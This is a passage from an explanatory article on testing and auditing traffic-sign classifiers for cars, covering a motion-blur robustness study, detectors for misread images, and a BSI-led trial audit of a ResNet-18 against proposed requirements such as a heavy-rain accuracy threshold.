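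Because the program records every setting, one could vary only the light or only the wear and measure the effect. Sielemann and colleagues did this only for motion blur, so the network's sensitivity to light and wear remains unmeasured. Their robustness measure is a level of correct answers supported by statistical tests. For a ResNet-18 trained on real photographs, it fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. They also calculated the share of the evidence for each answer that lay on the sign rather than in the background. This share fell from 0.74 to 0.58, so blur affected what the network relied on more than it affected its answers.

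Another approach is to accept that the classifier will misread some images and to try to detect them. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, simulated camera failures in two public sets of sign images and compared five strategies, including augmentation and noise removal. Programs that detect damaged images or likely mistakes caught a large share of the images that the classifier would have misread, but also discarded some that it would have read correctly. Losing a few frames may be acceptable in a car, provided the detector doesn't reject every frame of a sign.

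### A trial audit

Someone also has to decide how robust a system must be. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes 50 requirements for AI in vehicles. The work was a joint project of BSI, the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. The existing safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, was written for conventional software. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, and the proposal bases the strength of each recommendation on the same levels.

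The paper works through three requirements, all "highly recommended" at every level:

- performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error;
- the data for training, testing and evaluation must be independent of each other;
- developers must explain the model's decisions, so that an auditor can compare them with the intended design.

For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the test conditions, runs the test or examines the documents, and gives a pass or fail verdict. The trial audit used a ResNet-18 trained on the German traffic signs without augmentation. For the first requirement, the auditors chose heavy rain as the worst case and 90% as the lowest acceptable accuracy. The network failed, with about 79% accuracy on 2,580 images with simulated rain. Under a pixel attack, its accuracy was about 21%.

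Despite its name, the rain test measures average-case robustness, because it does not search for rain patterns that make the network fail. The 90% threshold was only an example, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to justify both the threshold and the realism of the rain.

The three requirements apply to the finished system and don't prescribe augmentation, so a developer may reach 90% by any means. The obvious way would be to train on simulated rain, but the audit did not test a second network trained that way. If the developer and the auditor used the same rain software, a pass would show little about real rain. The paper's definition of independent data covers shared photographs, such as frames from one video, but doesn't mention shared software. Mintun and colleagues used a second set of corruptions to expose the same problem in augmentations that resembled the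 original benchmark.

The network passed the requirement on explanations because heat maps for 60 images of each kind of sign showed that it relied mostly on the centre of the picture. The sign is nearly always in the centre in this benchmark, so the heat maps are weak evidence that the network uses the sign's shape and symbol. Calculating the share of the heat map inside the sign's exact outline, as in the motion-blur test, would be more informative.

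The full list of requirements is in BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). According to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project was to develop concrete test criteria for automated driving. BSI (2023) presented both projects as examples of field-specific work that would feed into general guidelines. BSI has since published a draft of such general criteria, called A5. The consultancy usd describes A5's first part as a basic module independent of technology and application, which leaves questions such as how much rain a traffic sign classifier must withstand to more specific rules.
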